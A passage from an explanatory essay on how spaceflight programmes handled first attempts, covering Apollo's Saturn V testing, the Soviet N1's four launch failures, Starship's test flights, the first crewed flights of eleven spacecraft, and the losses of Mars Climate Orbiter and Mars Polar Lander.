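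Pogo shook the whole rocket when the pulsing of the F-1 engines came close to the natural frequency of the rocket's structure. The engines pulsed at about 5.5 cycles a second, and the structure's frequency changed during flight, peaking at 5.25. Engineers added pockets of helium to the oxygen lines to cushion the pulses, and test-fired a first stage with this change in August 1968. The test could show that the engines still ran properly, but not that the change stopped pogo, because a stage clamped to a stand does not vibrate like a complete rocket in flight.

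### A crew on the third Saturn V

NASA had intended to put astronauts on the third Saturn V if the second flew well. After Apollo 6, the flight record alone could not justify doing so. With one clean flight out of two, the statistical method in the FAA's guidance gives a 95% range for the success rate of about 6% to 94%. NASA relied instead on having found the causes of Apollo 6's problems and tested fixes on the ground. The new igniter line also flew on Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo mission, launched on a Saturn IB in October 1968, but the fix for pogo had never flown.

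The third flight also became more ambitious. Its lunar module was late, so George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, proposed sending the crew around the Moon without one. The contractors were close to agreeing that the rocket was ready when Grau asked for one more complete check, and his staff found many small mistakes. NASA's acting head, Thomas Paine, approved the lunar flight in November.

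Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968 without pogo, and its three astronauts became the first people to orbit the Moon. They depended on the spacecraft's main engine to get home because, without a lunar module, they had no other engine powerful enough to leave lunar orbit.

### The lunar module and the first landing

The lunar module had a lower part with an engine for landing and an upper part with an engine for leaving the Moon. NASA could not rehearse a whole landing under real conditions, so it practised as many of the steps as it could on earlier flights.

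| Flight | Date | What NASA did for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | Flew a complete Saturn V |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Flew a lunar module, without a crew |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | No major new step |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Flew a crew in an Apollo spacecraft |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Put a crew on a Saturn V and sent it to lunar orbit |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Flew a crew in a lunar module, in Earth orbit |
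| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Flew a lunar module near the Moon |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Landed a crew on the Moon and launched it again |

Apollo 5 used the Saturn IB originally assigned to Grissom's crew. Its lunar module was months late, partly because of leaks in the ascent engine. In orbit, both of the module's engines fired and its two parts separated. On Apollo 9, two astronauts moved into a lunar module and tested its engines, and the crew practised docking. Apollo 10's lunar module descended to about 15 kilometres above the Moon before returning to the main spacecraft.

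Apollo 11 then had to make the final powered descent, land, support two people on the surface and take off again. Uncrewed Surveyor probes had already made soft landings, so engineers knew that the ground could bear a lander. The ascent engine had worked in space on three missions, but nobody had launched a crewed spacecraft from the Moon. The engine had no backup, so its failure would have stranded the two astronauts.

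Apollo was still dangerous after two successful landings. Pogo shut down one of the second stage's engines early during the launch of Apollo 13 in April 1970, and two days later an oxygen tank exploded in the spacecraft. Work on the ground had damaged the tank. After a countdown rehearsal, technicians could not empty it normally, so they ran its heaters for hours to boil off the oxygen. The launch site supplied a higher voltage than the heaters' safety switches could handle, so the switches welded shut and the heat ruined the insulation on wires inside the tank. The crew survived by using the lunar module's oxygen, power and engine. Apollo 8 carried no lunar module, so the same explosion on that flight would almost certainly have killed everyone aboard.

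Apollo 11 was the first attempt to land people on the Moon and bring them back, but earlier flights had already tested most of the equipment and most of the journey. It used the sixth Saturn V and the fourth lunar module to fly, and its crew was the third to orbit the Moon. It also wasn't a first critical try, because NASA could have sent another crew if this one had died.

Apollo 4 was closer to a true first attempt, because two of the rocket's three stages had never flown. But it carried no crew, and NASA could have launched another Saturn V if this one had exploded. Its success fits Carlsmith's point about learning at lower stakes, since Rocketdyne had destroyed several F-1 engines on test stands before five flew together.

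## The Soviet N1 and Starship, rockets tested in flight

The Soviet Union launched four N1 Moon rockets between February 1969 and November 1972 and lost all of them. None flew long enough to light its second stage. The N1 was 105 metres tall, compared with 111 for the Saturn V, according to Air & Space. The Soviet government kept the N1 so secret that in 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite said the Russians had never been in the race to the Moon, as Siddiqi (2014) recounts in *Fighting Each Other*.

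*Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011) gives an insider's account. Chertok was a deputy to Sergei Korolev, the N1's first chief designer, and his departments built the rocket's engine-control system. He admits that the system had faults, but he had a reason to want more of the blame to fall on the engines.

### Why nobody fired the whole first stage

The N1's first stage had 30 engines because Soviet industry had not mastered very large ones. The original design had 24 in a ring, and the designers added six in the middle so the rocket could carry more. The engines came from Nikolai Kuznetsov's design bureau, which made jet engines for aircraft. The bureau started with no experience of rocket engines and no proper stands for testing them.

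Engineers fired test versions of the N1's upper stages on an older rocket's test stand, which they had adapted. They ran the second stage's eight engines together in June 1968, and the third stage's four engines together three times by early 1969. They had no stand for the first stage, which was 17 metres wide at its base and too big to transport. Workers assembled it at the launch site, so a stand would probably have had to be there too.

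Leonid Voskresensky, a colleague of Korolev's, argued for building a stand to test-fire the N1's complete first stage on the ground. Korolev accepted a plan without one. Chertok later blamed the decision on a wish to save money, and admitted that nobody else had dared to side with Voskresensky in public.

The N1 programme was certainly short of money. In December 1966 Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the space industry's main research institute, told senior officials that the planned Moon landing in 1968 was impossible. The N1 needed extra funding equal to five times the combined budget of all Soviet space programmes. Mozzhorin also wanted to spend more on ground tests, because he thought the N1 was too big to develop the way Soviet engineers developed missiles, through repeated flight failures. Dmitri Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry, was furious. The N1's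 builders privately agreed with Mozzhorin, but their acting head told Ustinov that they would meet the deadline if they got help. The builders had long understated their costs to avoid frightening the finance ministry.

Another obstacle was that an engine could not be flown once it had been fired, so a static firing of the complete stage would have used up 30 engines. Instead, inspectors fired two engines from each batch of six, and if both passed, the other four went into a rocket without ever having been fired.

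Batch sampling can reveal a fault that all the engines share, but it often misses a fault in just one. If one engine in a batch of six was bad, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of picking it, and if they didn't, it flew. An engine specialist named Raykov wanted to fire four engines out of every eight, which would have raised the chance to one in two. The factory would then have had to throw away an engine for every one that flew, or about 500 over the 12 planned flights.

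Raykov worried most about the pumps that fed liquid oxygen to the engines. Kuznetsov's engine burned its fuel at about twice the pressure of the F-1, and on the test stand an oxygen pump sometimes caught fire and destroyed the engine in less than a hundredth of a second. Raykov suspected that the spinning part of the pump shifted under load and scraped its housing. In pure oxygen, such scraping is enough to cause an explosion.

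### The KORD engine-control system

With so many engines, the designers expected some to fail in flight, so they included KORD, an automatic system that monitored all 42 engines on the N1's three stages. Its sensors measured combustion chamber pressure, pump speed, the temperature of the gas leaving the pump's turbine, and pressure pulses in the gas generator that supplied the turbine. If a reading passed its limit, KORD signalled the control system to shut that engine down. On the first stage, the control system also shut down the engine directly opposite to keep the thrust balanced. The rocket could lose two such pairs even at liftoff, because the remaining engines would run harder and for longer.

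KORD could do nothing about a pump that exploded in a hundredth of a second. It could also mistake electrical noise for a failing engine. To save weight, the N1 carried a turbine-driven generator instead of batteries, and in ground tests the generator's alternating current put up to 15 volts of interference on KORD's power lines. Engineers added capacitors that cut this to one volt and thought they had solved the problem.

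### The four launches

The first N1 lifted off on 21 February 1969, and KORD immediately shut down a healthy engine. Small explosive charges that opened the fuel valves had caused a voltage spike, which KORD registered as a pump running too fast. The opposite engine stopped too. The rocket could fly on the other 28, but vibration broke two thin pipes leading to pressure sensors. Hot gas escaped from one and kerosene from the other, and the mixture ignited 55 seconds into the flight. The fire burned through the cables' insulation, current from the generator reached KORD's sensor lines, and at about 69 seconds KORD shut down the remaining engines.

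Investigators worked this out from radio data within about a month. Engineers then separated the cables, wrapped the engines in asbestos and stopped the pressure-pulse readings from triggering a shutdown. Chertok believed that a static firing of the complete stage, with its real cables and power supply, would have revealed many of these problems.

The second launch, on 3 July 1969, was far more destructive. An oxygen pump exploded a quarter of a second before liftoff and damaged the engines around it. The rocket rose about 200 metres, lost all but one of its engines, and fell back onto the pad with some 2,500 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen. Nobody was hurt. A second pad three kilometres away survived, but Vladimir Barmin, who was responsible for the launch site, refused to allow another launch until the engineers made sure a failing rocket would fall elsewhere.

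Kuznetsov's team blamed a piece of metal that had got into the pump, perhaps from a sensor. Raykov still suspected the pump itself. He had reason to doubt that debris was the cause, because testers had once deliberately thrown metal shavings and nuts into a pump without stopping it. Accepting his explanation would have meant grounding the N1. The engineers instead guarded against both possible causes by adding filters ahead of the pumps and widening the clearances inside them. They also added a fire-extinguishing system, blocked all engine shutdowns for the first 50 seconds and made the rocket steer away from the pad.

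The third N1 did not fly until 27 June 1971, according to the space journalist Anatoly Zak. It began to spin about its long axis faster than its steering could correct, and broke up in less than a minute. Engineers blamed the spin on exhaust from the 30 engines interacting with the air around the rocket's base. They fitted the next rocket with new thrusters to control spin.

The fourth flight, on 23 November 1972, came closest to succeeding. The rocket flew normally for almost 107 seconds, until another oxygen pump exploded seven seconds before the first stage was due to separate. Kuznetsov argued that the structure might have failed first, when the six central engines shut down on schedule. But sensors had recorded a shock spreading outwards from a single engine, and Valentin Likhushin, whom Chertok had asked for an independent opinion, thought a pump explosion was the most likely cause.

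By then Kuznetsov's bureau was already testing a better engine, which could be fired on the ground and then flown. It was meant for the fifth N1, but the N1 never flew with the new engines. Before the fourth launch, Chertok had told the responsible minister that the engines were the only thing he was afraid of. He still argued for going ahead, because refitting the rocket would cost more than losing it and they would learn something about the other systems from the flight.

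### Would a static firing have saved the N1?

| | Saturn V | N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Government committed to a Moon landing | 1961 | 1964 |
| Funding | Enough for a landing in 1969 | Far too little for the official schedule |
| First-stage engines | 5 | 30 |
| Firings of each first-stage engine before launch | 3 | None |
| Static firings of the complete first stage | Every one that flew | None |
| Launches that reached orbit | 13 of 13 | 0 of 4 |

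The missing static firing, to which Chertok attributes almost the whole difference, probably explains the failure of the first launch. It is a weaker explanation for the oxygen pump failures that destroyed two of the four rockets. Two of the 120 first-stage engines on the four rockets exploded. At that rate, a 30-engine stage would have an explosion in about 40% of firings, so one static firing could easily have missed the fault, though several would probably have found it. For a five-engine stage, the risk would be about 8%. Two explosions are too few to give a reliable rate, but they illustrate how much harder it is to make 30 engines work together than five.

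A static firing might not have prevented the third failure either, since a stage clamped to the ground cannot spin. While the engines could run only once, a static firing would have tested their design but not the engines that flew. Reusable engines might therefore have helped the N1 more than a test stand.

Some other explanations for the N1's failure mainly explain the lack of testing. RussianSpaceWeb argues that the Soviets started too late ever to catch up. The late start explains why they lost the race and, together with a lack of money, helps explain why they skipped tests. Korolev's death in January 1966 deprived the project of its most forceful leader, but he had already agreed to do without the test stand.

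Rivalry between the design bureaus explains more, because it affected the choice of engine. Korolev had fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, so he turned to Kuznetsov, whose bureau was new to rockets. Glushko had offered a much larger engine, though it burned toxic propellants. Another designer, Vladimir Chelomey, was still working on a competing Moon rocket in 1969. The Americans had arguments too, but they gave their most difficult engine to a company with experience in rockets.

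### Starship's losses and its first orbit

After the second N1 failure, Marshal Nikolai Krylov, the head of the Soviet missile forces, sent the project a critical letter. He pointed out that Soviet engineers used up 20 to 60 missiles in test flights before a new type was reliable, and that nobody could do this with a rocket the size of the N1. Chertok agreed and concluded that a large rocket has to work on its first real mission, so its builders should test everything they can on the ground and use trial flights only for the rest.

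SpaceX has since shown that a company with enough money can lose very large rockets and carry on. Starship is 124 metres tall, and its booster has 33 engines. Unlike the N1's builders, SpaceX can fire an engine on the ground and then fly it, and it fired the assembled booster at half power before the first launch. The Saturn V's first stages received a stronger test. On Starship's first flight, in April 2023, several engines still failed, and the rocket tumbled until its self-destruct system went off.

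The next flights got steadily further. On the second, in November 2023, the stages separated before both exploded. The third ship broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and the fourth survived re-entry and made a controlled splashdown. On the fifth flight, in October 2024, SpaceX caught the returning booster with mechanical arms on the launch tower.

Progress stalled when SpaceX introduced a redesigned ship. The seventh and eighth flights ended in explosions that scattered burning debris, the ninth fell short of its target, and another ship blew up on the ground before the tenth, according to Live Science's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time, then returns early*. The tenth and eleventh flights, in August and October 2025, went well. Two more flights in 2026 ended in controlled landings despite booster problems.

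SpaceX first tried to reach orbit on Starship's 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, and succeeded despite losing an engine during ascent. The ship released 26 satellites, but controllers brought it down after about three hours instead of the planned ten. It exploded after splashing down in the Pacific, as SpaceX had expected.

On 13 November SpaceX tried to recover both stages of the rocket for the first time. The booster missed its return to the tower, fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, WSVN reported. The company had caught three boosters before, but never one of this upgraded version. The ship continued into orbit, and the tower's arms caught it the next day. All 14 earlier ships had ended up in the ocean, some of them intentionally and some after breaking apart.

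Dreier (2026), in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*, contrasts this with the Vulcan rocket lost a day later, and concludes that the conservative approach does not guarantee stability. That is true, but the comparison is too favorable to Starship, because Vulcan reached orbit on its first flight, while SpaceX flew Starship 13 times before trying to reach orbit.

### When losing rockets is a good way to learn

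Nikolai Pilyugin, who later designed the N1's control system, said in 1949 that one failed launch taught engineers more than ten successful ones. An army colonel asked whether he wanted to launch rockets just to satisfy his curiosity. A failed launch can teach engineers a lot, but only if they can find the cause, fix it and fly again.

SpaceX could fly again much sooner than the Soviet Union could. It launched Starship 15 times in about three and a half years, while the N1 flew four times in slightly longer. Almost two years passed between the second and third N1 launches, largely because the second rocket had destroyed its pad. SpaceX protects its pad by sending a returning booster out to sea unless it passes a series of checks, which is apparently why the November booster came down in the Gulf.

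How far a rocket gets before it fails also matters. Every N1 was lost during the first stage's flight, so its builders never found out whether the upper stages worked in space. Starship's early flights failed at progressively later points, so each could reveal problems that the previous one had failed too early to reveal. But fixing the fault that destroyed one rocket does not remove its other faults. The seventh and eighth ships exploded at a similar point in the flight, for what SpaceX said were different reasons.

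Finally, testing rockets in flight requires someone who can bear the losses. SpaceX had the money to keep building, and it owned the satellites aboard Starship's first two orbital flights. However, the people living under the flight path had not agreed to the risk of falling debris. Losing vehicles also stops being an acceptable way to learn once they carry crews. NASA is paying SpaceX billions of dollars to develop Starship as a Moon lander, and astronauts could land in one as early as 2028.

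## First flights with people aboard

Eleven types of spacecraft have carried people into orbit, and ten of the eleven first crews came home alive. Vladimir Komarov, who flew the first crewed Soyuz for the Soviet Union in 1967, died when it crashed.

The table shows how many times each spacecraft flew without people before its first crew went into orbit. It leaves out dummy capsules and separate tests of escape systems. It also leaves out the Apollo lunar module, which could not return to Earth, and later versions of spacecraft that had already carried crews. For Mercury, it counts only flights on the Atlas, the rocket that put the capsule into orbit.

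| Spacecraft | First crew in orbit | Earlier uncrewed attempts | Result with a crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vostok (Soviet Union) | April 1961 | 7, of which 4 failed | Success |
| Mercury (US) | February 1962 | 5, of which 2 failed | Success |
| Voskhod (Soviet Union) | October 1964 | 1, successful | Success |
| Gemini (US) | March 1965 | 2, both successful | Success |
| Soyuz (Soviet Union) | April 1967 | 3, all failed | Cosmonaut killed |
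| Apollo (US) | October 1968 | 4, all returned, 2 with serious faults | Success |
| Space Shuttle (US) | April 1981 | None | Success |
| Shenzhou (China) | October 2003 | 4, of which 1 may have landed hard | Success |
| Crew Dragon (SpaceX) | May 2020 | 1, successful | Success |
| Starliner (Boeing) | June 2024 | 2, of which 1 failed | Crew safe, but returned on another craft |
| Orion (US) | April 2026 | 2, the second with heat shield damage | Success |

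The survival rate is 91%, but with only 11 cases the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 65% to 99%. If success also requires the mission to go as planned, Starliner's flight counts as a failure and the rate falls to 9 in 11 (82%).

Ten of these spacecraft also had an uncrewed first flight, and four of those flights failed (Vostok, Mercury, Soyuz and Starliner). The 60% success rate of these uncrewed flights is close to the 57% for new rockets since 2010. The first crewed flights did better than the uncrewed ones, though chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four.

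The two groups also differ in how much was new. By the time people boarded, engineers had usually flown the spacecraft without a crew and fixed what went wrong. Only the Shuttle carried a crew on its first launch, so it is the only clear first attempt among the 11 crewed flights.

### Soyuz 1

None of the three uncrewed Soyuz attempts succeeded. On the first, in November 1966, the ship could not hold its orientation for re-entry and never landed. RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse* traces this to thrusters that pushed the wrong way. Engineers had turned some of them around to keep their exhaust off the solar panels, but technicians apparently had not made the matching change to the control unit. Nobody ran the routine compressed-gas test that would have exposed the mistake.

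On the second attempt, in December, the engines shut down at ignition, and workers returned to the pad. The rocket's gyroscopes were still spinning and kept their direction in space while the rocket turned with the Earth. After about 27 minutes, the angle between them and the rocket passed a limit meant to detect a rocket tipping over, and the escape system fired. It pulled the empty capsule clear but started a fire that destroyed the rocket and killed three people. A test three days earlier had caused a similar but smaller fire, and engineers had not had time to analyse it.

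The third ship, Kosmos 140, flew fairly well in February 1967 until re-entry burned a hole in its base. The cabin lost pressure, and the capsule melted through the ice of the Aral Sea and sank. A crew without spacesuits would certainly have died, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-140*, yet Komarov wore a woollen suit instead of a spacesuit when he flew two months later.

A week after Kosmos 140 landed, most of the officials in charge favoured putting a crew on the next flight. They were under political pressure, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, because no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions, and Soviet leaders wanted a success around May Day. Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, also pointed out that a pilot could have corrected Kosmos 140's steering problems by hand. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head at the design bureau,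 objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing.

Komarov was supposed to dock his Soyuz with a second one carrying three cosmonauts. In mid-April engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships. According to The Space Review, Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but did not have strong enough grounds to object.

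Komarov launched on 23 April 1967. One of his two solar panels stayed folded, a navigation sensor fogged up, and thruster exhaust interfered with another sensor. Controllers cancelled the second launch. Komarov eventually lined the ship up for re-entry by hand, which supported Gagarin's argument, but he could do nothing when the main parachute stuck in its container. The small parachute that should have pulled it out stayed attached and tangled the reserve, and the capsule hit the ground at about 40 metres a second.

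The official inquiry concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container and trapped the parachute inside. According to The Space Review, the uncrewed attempts had not revealed this because the first ship never reached the point of opening its parachute, the second never launched, and the hole in the third let air out of the cabin, so nothing squeezed the container. Four drops from aircraft had gone well, which the investigators attributed to chance.

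Boris Chertok suspected instead that resin from the heat shield had got into the container during manufacture and made its walls sticky. The capsules used in the drop tests had a foam coating and did not go through that step. The Soyuz designer Konstantin Feoktistov found no support for this theory in the production records, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident*. Under either explanation, the second Soyuz probably had the same flaw, so the faults that spoiled Komarov's mission may have saved the lives of three other people.

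Even the engineers who opposed the launch had not suspected the parachutes. More meetings about the known faults probably would not have saved Komarov, but another complete uncrewed flight might have.

### The Shuttle's first launch

John Young and Robert Crippen flew the Shuttle Columbia on its first launch, STS-1, on 12 April 1981. In AmericaSpace's *‘When You Got Debts’* (2021), the astronaut Fred Haise argues that the flight would have been very difficult to automate and that a crew could work around problems. Henry Pohl, a senior NASA engineer, saw no need to risk people, because he thought automatic equipment would notice faults sooner and land the Shuttle better. The Soviet Union showed that an uncrewed flight was possible in 1988, when its shuttle Buran orbited the Earth and landed automatically.

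NASA had tested what it could. Astronauts had made gliding landings in a prototype in 1977, and engineers had fired Columbia's three main engines on the pad for 20 seconds. But nobody had launched the orbiter, its fuel tank and its two solid boosters together.

When the boosters ignited, they sent a pressure wave back at the orbiter. Engineers had predicted the wave from calculations and scale models, but it shook the orbiter harder than they expected. A strut supporting a propellant tank in the nose buckled (Wu and Zipay, 2020, *STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Subsystem Failure Assessment*). According to *Nonlinear Dynamic Analyses of STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Structural Failure* (Oliveri and Wu, 2024), the failure could have destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew.

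The wave also bent the body flap, a control surface under the engines, well past the point at which its hydraulics should have been damaged. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*, Young later said that he and Crippen would have ejected if they had known. Their ejection seats worked only for about the first 100 seconds. The flap was stronger than its design required, so they would have abandoned a spacecraft that could still land.

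Columbia also lost 16 heat-resistant tiles, and another 148 were damaged, according to NASA. Engineers reinforced the struts and sprayed more water around the boosters at launch to weaken the pressure wave. An uncrewed flight could have revealed the same problems without risking anyone. NASA later calculated that the early flights had been far more dangerous than it had believed.

### Starliner's crewed test

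Boeing's Starliner made two uncrewed flights before it carried people. On the first, in 2019, a clock error made it waste fuel, and it could not reach the International Space Station. The second reached the station in 2022, although several thrusters failed on the way.

Starliner had thruster failures again in June 2024, as it approached the station with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. For a time it could not fully control its position and orientation. The crew and controllers recovered enough control to dock, but after weeks of tests NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home in it. Starliner landed safely without them that September. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX Crew Dragon in March 2025, nine months into a trip planned for 8 to 14 days, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026).

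The spacecraft's landing without a crew suggests that the astronauts would have survived the return, but NASA could not have known this beforehand. NASA had another option because in 2014 it had paid both Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft, so that it could use one if the other had problems.

In February 2026 NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Administrator Jared Isaacman said the most troubling failures were in leadership and decision-making, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). He said support for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and NASA had known too little about the spacecraft to certify it with confidence. The thruster failures in 2022 had been a warning, like the booster trouble on Vulcan's second flight.

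### Artemis II and its heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon and returned safely on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in late 2022. Its heat shield is supposed to char and wear away gradually, but engineers found that pieces of charred material had broken off. The NASA inspector general's audit *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also lists melted bolts and 24 faults in the power system.

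Engineers traced the loss to gas trapped inside Avcoat, the shield's material. Avcoat gives off gas when heated, and this batch was not porous enough to let it escape, so pressure built up and cracked the outer layer. OKdiario's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) explains that this happened mainly during a "skip" re-entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then descends again.

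NASA had already built the next shield from similar material. It kept that shield and shortened the re-entry path so the shield would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the cracking. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to fly a crew. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had helped review the investigation and thought NASA had the problem under control. Both views had evidence behind them, since engineers had reproduced the damage on the ground but nobody had flown this shield on the new path. NASA had been in a similar position before Apollo 8, when it had tested its fix for pogo on the ground but never in flight.

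Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. In *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’* (Gioino, 2026), the flight director, Jeff Radigan, used those words to describe re-entry, which succeeded. Engineers later counted nine places where charred material had come off the heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and NASA (2026) concluded that the shield had performed as expected.

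The large drop in damage is good evidence that NASA had found the cause. It is weaker evidence about whether the risk was acceptable beforehand, because the crew would probably have survived even if the chance of losing them had been one in 20.

### What the higher survival rate cost

The 11 spacecraft made 31 uncrewed attempts before their first crewed flights, and ten of those attempts failed. Nine of the spacecraft had at least one successful uncrewed flight, and all nine crews survived. The other two, Soyuz and the Shuttle, had none. The Soyuz pilot died, and both Shuttle astronauts could have died. These two cases are weak evidence for the early Soviet rule, broken for Soyuz 1, that a fully successful automatic flight should come before a crewed one.

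Rehearsals also take time. In January 1961 a Redstone rocket carrying a chimpanzee in a Mercury capsule flew too high and too far. Wernher von Braun insisted on another uncrewed launch, which succeeded in March. Alan Shepard made the first American spaceflight, a short suborbital one, on 5 May. Gagarin had orbited the Earth 23 days earlier, so without the extra test the United States would probably have made the first human spaceflight. NASA waited more than three years between the uncrewed Artemis I and the crewed Artemis II, while Soviet officials launched Komarov about ten weeks after Kosmos 140 came back with a hole in its base.

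None of the 11 crews used an escape system to get away from a failing rocket, so escape systems do not explain the survival rate. They have saved people on later flights, including two Soyuz crews, in 1983 and 2018. Spare strength and backups helped the first crews more. Columbia's flap withstood more than its designers had planned for, and Wilmore and Williams had a space station to wait in and another spacecraft to take them home.

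Some of the other successful flights also had problems that the table doesn't show. Cables kept Gagarin's capsule attached to its equipment module for about ten minutes after the two should have separated. On China's first crewed flight, the rocket shook so badly that Yang Liwei thought he was going to die. If Columbia and Starliner had both been lost with their crews, the survival rate would be 8 in 11, or 73%.

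The rate also leaves out people who died on the ground. Besides the three people killed by the Soyuz fire in 1966, three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 rehearsal, and two technicians died in a nitrogen leak while preparing Columbia for its first launch.

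## Space probes that were lost and space probes that were saved

Seven countries and space agencies have tried to put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars, and only three succeeded on their first attempt: the European Space Agency (ESA), India and the United Arab Emirates. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and China failed. However, rocket failures destroyed the first Soviet and American orbiters, and the first Chinese one was travelling on a Russian probe that got stuck in Earth orbit. Six of the seven succeeded with the first orbiter they got on its way to Mars. The exception was Japan, whose Nozomi probe lost fuel through a faulty valve and flew past the planet in 2003.

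Landing on Mars has been harder. Two of five first attempts succeeded, those of the United States in 1976 and China in 2021. The first Soviet lander to reach Mars crashed in 1971. Britain's Beagle 2 reached the surface in 2003 but never made contact, apparently because its solar panels did not all open. ESA's Schiaparelli crashed in 2016.

First uses of a landing method have a similar record, with three successes in seven.

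| Landing method | First use on Mars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute and braking rocket | Mars 2 (Soviet Union), 1971 | Crashed |
| Throttled engines and legs | Viking 1 (US), 1976 | Success |
| Airbags | Pathfinder (US), 1997 | Success |
| Engines firing in pulses, and legs | Mars Polar Lander (US), 1999 | Lost |
| Hard impact without a parachute | Deep Space 2 (US), 1999 | Both probes lost |
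| Rover lowered on cords from a flying stage | Curiosity (US), 2012 | Success |
| Engines, then a drop onto a crushable base | Schiaparelli (ESA), 2016 | Crashed |

NASA has landed successfully on Mars in nine of ten attempts, not counting the two small Deep Space 2 probes, so most of its landings with new methods worked too. It also lost two Mars orbiters in the 1990s. Investigators explained one of the orbiter losses almost completely, but they could identify only the most likely cause of the other and of the failed landing, Mars Polar Lander.

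### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. The orbiter cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. The spacecraft was a new design, but NASA had put others into orbit around Mars before. Lockheed Martin built the orbiter and ran it day to day, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it.

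NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a mistake about units. The orbiter had a single solar panel on one side, so the pressure of sunlight slowly twisted it. Wheels inside the spacecraft countered this by spinning faster, and small thrusters fired to let them slow down before they reached their limit. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, and the navigators had to allow for this.

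The navigators got the size of each push from Lockheed Martin's ground software. The specification required this impulse (force multiplied by time) to be in newton-seconds, but the software wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons. The navigators read the numbers as newton-seconds, so their model underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

A few such errors would have done little harm, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter by 180 degrees every day so that the twisting would cancel out. They later decided the flips were unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators how this would affect their work. The navigators had also assumed the orbiter was much like the earlier Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar panels were symmetrical.

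The error was hard to see in the tracking data. Navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the Earth. Most of the thrust was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and the Earth, so it barely affected the measurements. Over nine months, the thrust lowered the orbiter's closest approach to Mars.

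| Stage | Lowest altitude on the first pass |
|---|---|
| Planned after the last course correction, on 15 September 1999 | 226 km |
| Estimated during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimated about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the orbiter could survive | 80 km |
| Calculated afterwards with the right units | 57 km |

On 23 September the orbiter fired its engine and passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted. Controllers never heard from it again.

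The navigators had seen signs of trouble for months. File errors kept them from using Lockheed Martin's figures until April, and within a week of using them they could tell that the figures were too low. One of their three ways of calculating the path consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did. They discussed the discrepancies by email but never filed the formal report that would have forced somebody to resolve them. The orbiter had also been calculating the effect of each firing itself, in the right units, and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

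The team had one more chance to raise the orbiter's path, an optional fifth course correction. Somebody proposed it shortly before arrival, but nobody had worked out or tested the procedure, and the commands for entering orbit left no time for it. JPL was running three Mars missions at once, and the orbiter had one dedicated navigator, who worked with the team's leader.

These warnings were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight, since even the final estimate of 110 kilometres was above the danger level. Still, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers four days after the loss, and two days later they had found the mistake. Finding it required no new knowledge about Mars or thrusters, which makes the loss a clear case of what engineers call a process error. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said that "the problem here was not the error" but NASA's failure to detect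 it, according to SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. The investigators' findings support him, since most of the eight contributing causes they list are missed opportunities to catch the mistake.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars ten weeks later, on 3 December 1999, and controllers never heard from it after it turned to enter the atmosphere. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the computer probably shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground because it falsely registered a landing.

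Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The computer read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. It had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But when the legs sprang open at about 1,500 metres, the jolt made the sensors give a false signal. In tests these signals lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings in a row.

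The computer stored the false landing signal but did not act on it at first. About a minute later, at an altitude of 40 metres, it began to use the sensors. It first checked whether any of them was stuck in the "on" position, but the false signals had ended by then, so the sensors passed. The stored result still showed a landing, so the computer cut the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres a second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

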